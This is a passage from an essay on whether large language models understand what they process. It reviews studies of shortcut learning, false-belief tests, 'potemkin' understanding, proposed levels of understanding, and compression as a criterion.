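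In Hinton's family trees, one could swap every English name with its Italian counterpart and the pattern of facts would stay the same, so the relations alone don't connect "Victoria" with one woman rather than another. Real language has far more relations, and they are much less symmetrical, so it allows fewer such swaps. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared how language models arrange colour words with how people perceive the colours. The models had learned only from text, yet the two arrangements matched to a significant degree, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. A model can apparently learn from text alone that red is closer to orange than to blue.

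Later language models can also give sensible advice about bears and sticks, so Bender and Koller were too pessimistic about what a system could do with text. As a defender of their view could point out, these models are only passing on what people wrote about bears, but most people's knowledge of bears also comes from other people's words. Many current models also train on images. Bender and Koller accepted that a system might learn meaning from data that connect language with something outside it, so their argument in its original form does not apply to those models.

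### Right definitions, wrong examples

Neither Searle's argument nor Bender and Koller's definition makes understanding easy to test. Researchers have mostly looked for cases where a model succeeds for the wrong reason.

In 2019, Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao examined a test in which a system has to choose which of two assumptions makes an argument work. BERT, a language model from 2018, scored up to 77 per cent, only three points below people with no training in the task. Niven and Kao found that it was using cues such as the word "not". When only one of the two options contained "not", that option was correct 61 per cent of the time. When they added a mirrored version of each problem so that these cues no longer helped, BERT did no better than guessing. It had successfully combined soft rules, as Hinton describes, but those rules had almost nothing to do with the arguments.

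Tests of whether models can work out what other people believe have a similar history. Wright reports that GPT-3 answered 40 per cent of one set of standard questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 95 per cent. In one typical question, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and the model has to say what someone who reads the label will think is inside. When the psychologist Tomer Ullman changed the question in 2023 to make the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still answered that the person would expect chocolate. It seems to have learned that people believe labels, which is usually true, without taking account of what they can see.

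Marina Mancoridis and colleagues turned this kind of failure into a general test in 2025. (One of them, Keyon Vafa, also led the study of planetary orbits.) They began by asking why an exam works for people. Let $f^*$ be the correct way of sorting examples of a concept from everything else, and let $F_h$ be all the ways in which people sort them, including their usual misunderstandings. A good exam is a small set of questions $S$ such that

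$$f \in F_h \ \text{ and }\ f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{ for all } x \in S \ \Rightarrow\ f=f^*$$

No person who gets these questions right misunderstands the concept, but this guarantee covers only the misunderstandings that people have. A model might misunderstand the concept in a way that no person would, much like someone who means "quus" by "plus", and then a perfect score would not show that it understands. Mancoridis and colleagues called such cases "potemkins", after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

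Researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 per cent of the time. The researchers then asked each model to use the concepts it had defined correctly.

| Task | Failure score |
|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example | 0.55 |
| Write an example | 0.40 |
| Edit a text so that it becomes an example, or stops being one | 0.40 |

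GPT-4o, for instance, explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to fill in a missing word in such a poem, it chose one that didn't rhyme, then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

The first score in the table, 0.55, corresponds to only about 27 per cent of answers being wrong, because a score of 1 on that task means doing no better than guessing, which would be right half the time. Some of the concepts, such as rhyme and verse forms that depend on counting syllables, are also awkward for a system that receives tokens instead of sounds. A more basic objection is that the test relies on the assumption that people who can define a concept can also use it. Teachers know many students who can recite the definition of the sunk-cost fallacy but fail to spot an example. If such failures are common in people, asking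 for a definition is a poor way to test anyone's understanding, and the models' failures are less peculiar than the name "potemkin" suggests.

Another part of the study avoids this problem by comparing each model with itself. The researchers asked a model to write an example of a concept, or something that was not quite an example, and then asked it which of the two it had written. On a scale where 0 means complete consistency and 1 means guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64. Two models that reason in writing before they answer, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, scored below 0.05. So not all language models are as inconsistent as GPT-4o, and writing out intermediate steps seems to remove most of the inconsistency.

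One would expect these results if a model's knowledge consists of many local regularities. Textbooks and websites repeat the definition of a concept in nearly the same words, which gives a model much practice at producing it. Applying the concept to a new poem depends on other regularities, so a model can define the concept correctly and still misapply it. Barman and colleagues found the same gap between stating a formula and applying it.

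### Kinds and degrees of understanding

Sorensen (2023), in *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*, describes a student who had argued with Hinton about whether ChatGPT understands. After Hinton's 2023 lecture in Toronto, the student said he was still undecided because the answer depended on the definition of "understanding". Several researchers have since tried to make progress by dividing the concept up.

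Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, cite a survey of 480 language researchers, who split 51 to 49 per cent over whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. Mitchell and Krakauer argue that there are distinct modes of understanding, each with its own strengths. People rely on concepts and on models of cause and effect, which let them learn from little experience, while language models rely on statistical connections on a scale that no person could hold in mind. Human understanding suits problems where knowledge is limited and causes matter a great deal, and the statistical kind suits problems that require an enormous store of recorded knowledge.

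Researchers can test this view. Systems with the statistical kind of understanding should do best where the records are plentiful and worst where a small change to a familiar situation reverses the answer, as with the transparent bag. A single system may have more than one kind of understanding. The network that learned to trace variables through short programs combined a statistical shortcut with a general procedure.

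Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz proposed a scale in 2025 that depends on what researchers find inside a model, not on how well it answers. It has three levels:

- **Conceptual understanding:** the model has a feature that connects the different ways in which something can appear, such as a name, a description and a picture of the same bridge.
- **Understanding of the state of the world:** the model connects features to represent facts, and keeps track of changes. The Othello network does this for the discs on its board.
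- **Principled understanding:** the model stops relying on a collection of separate facts and finds a mechanism that connects them, as the network for addition modulo 113 did.

On this scale, the small network understands modular addition better than Llama understands ordinary addition, although Llama has learned far more about everything else. That ranking seems right. The scale also gives Hinton a more useful answer than yes or no. He treats any interaction of features as understanding, so he has no obvious way to say that one network understands a subject better than another with the same score.

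Beckmann and Queloz also note that language models often run several mechanisms for the same task in parallel, some principled and some not. A model can therefore understand a principle and still give an answer that ignores it. They conclude that models have forms of understanding but strange minds, and that researchers should study how those minds work instead of arguing over whether they understand. Searle would not have accepted any of the three levels as understanding, since he could carry out every mechanism by hand. To place a model on the scale, researchers must also identify its mechanisms, which they have done for only a few narrow tasks.

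### Does understanding require compression?

The highest level on this scale resembles the few general principles, from which the rest follows, that scientists want from a theory. Hinton conceded in 1986 that they would not normally accept a theory made up of a very large number of statistical laws. The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld argued in 2019 that understanding something largely consists of having a compressed description of it from which a person can work out a lot of useful information.

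Addition modulo 113 shows how much shorter a formula can be than a table of answers. A table of all 12,769 sums needs about 6.8 bits per answer, or 87,000 bits in total. The formula `(a+b)%113`, which means the same thing in many programming languages, takes 72 bits.

Judging how compressed a network is is harder. The network that learned these sums has more than 200,000 weights, so its file is much larger than the table. Yet a short trigonometric description accounts for nearly everything it does. The number of weights therefore doesn't show whether a network has compressed its knowledge.

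Hinton now uses compression to argue that the models understand. He told Mounk that the largest models have to fit trillions of bits of knowledge into about a trillion connections, which they can do only by finding what different things have in common. In the Hobart lecture, he described asking GPT-4 why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. The model's answer was that both are chain reactions, on very different scales of time and energy. A compost heap produces heat faster as it gets hotter, and a bomb produces neutrons faster as it releases more of them, so one pattern covers both. But a single answer can't show that the model stores the two facts together, and the same comparison may have appeared in its training data.

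Pressure to compress also doesn't guarantee general principles. Llama was under the same pressure and still learned thousands of partial rules for arithmetic, perhaps because sums make up so little of its training text that a better method would barely have improved its predictions. By Hinton's figures, the brain is under much less pressure than a language model, since it has connections to spare, yet people found the laws of acids and bases. They did it slowly, with written records, experiments and other people's criticism, and most chemists learned the laws from a book. If compression into principles is the mark of understanding, most people owe much of their understanding to a long public process.

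People understand jokes, faces and their friends' moods, though nobody has found short principles for any of them. If all understanding required compression into such principles, people wouldn't understand these things, so a lack of compression can't be a general objection to Hinton's soft rules. The objection is stronger where short principles do exist, as in arithmetic and mechanics. Someone who knows the principle can add numbers of any length or predict the path of a newly discovered comet, while a system with only partial rules tends to fail on cases unlike those it learned from.
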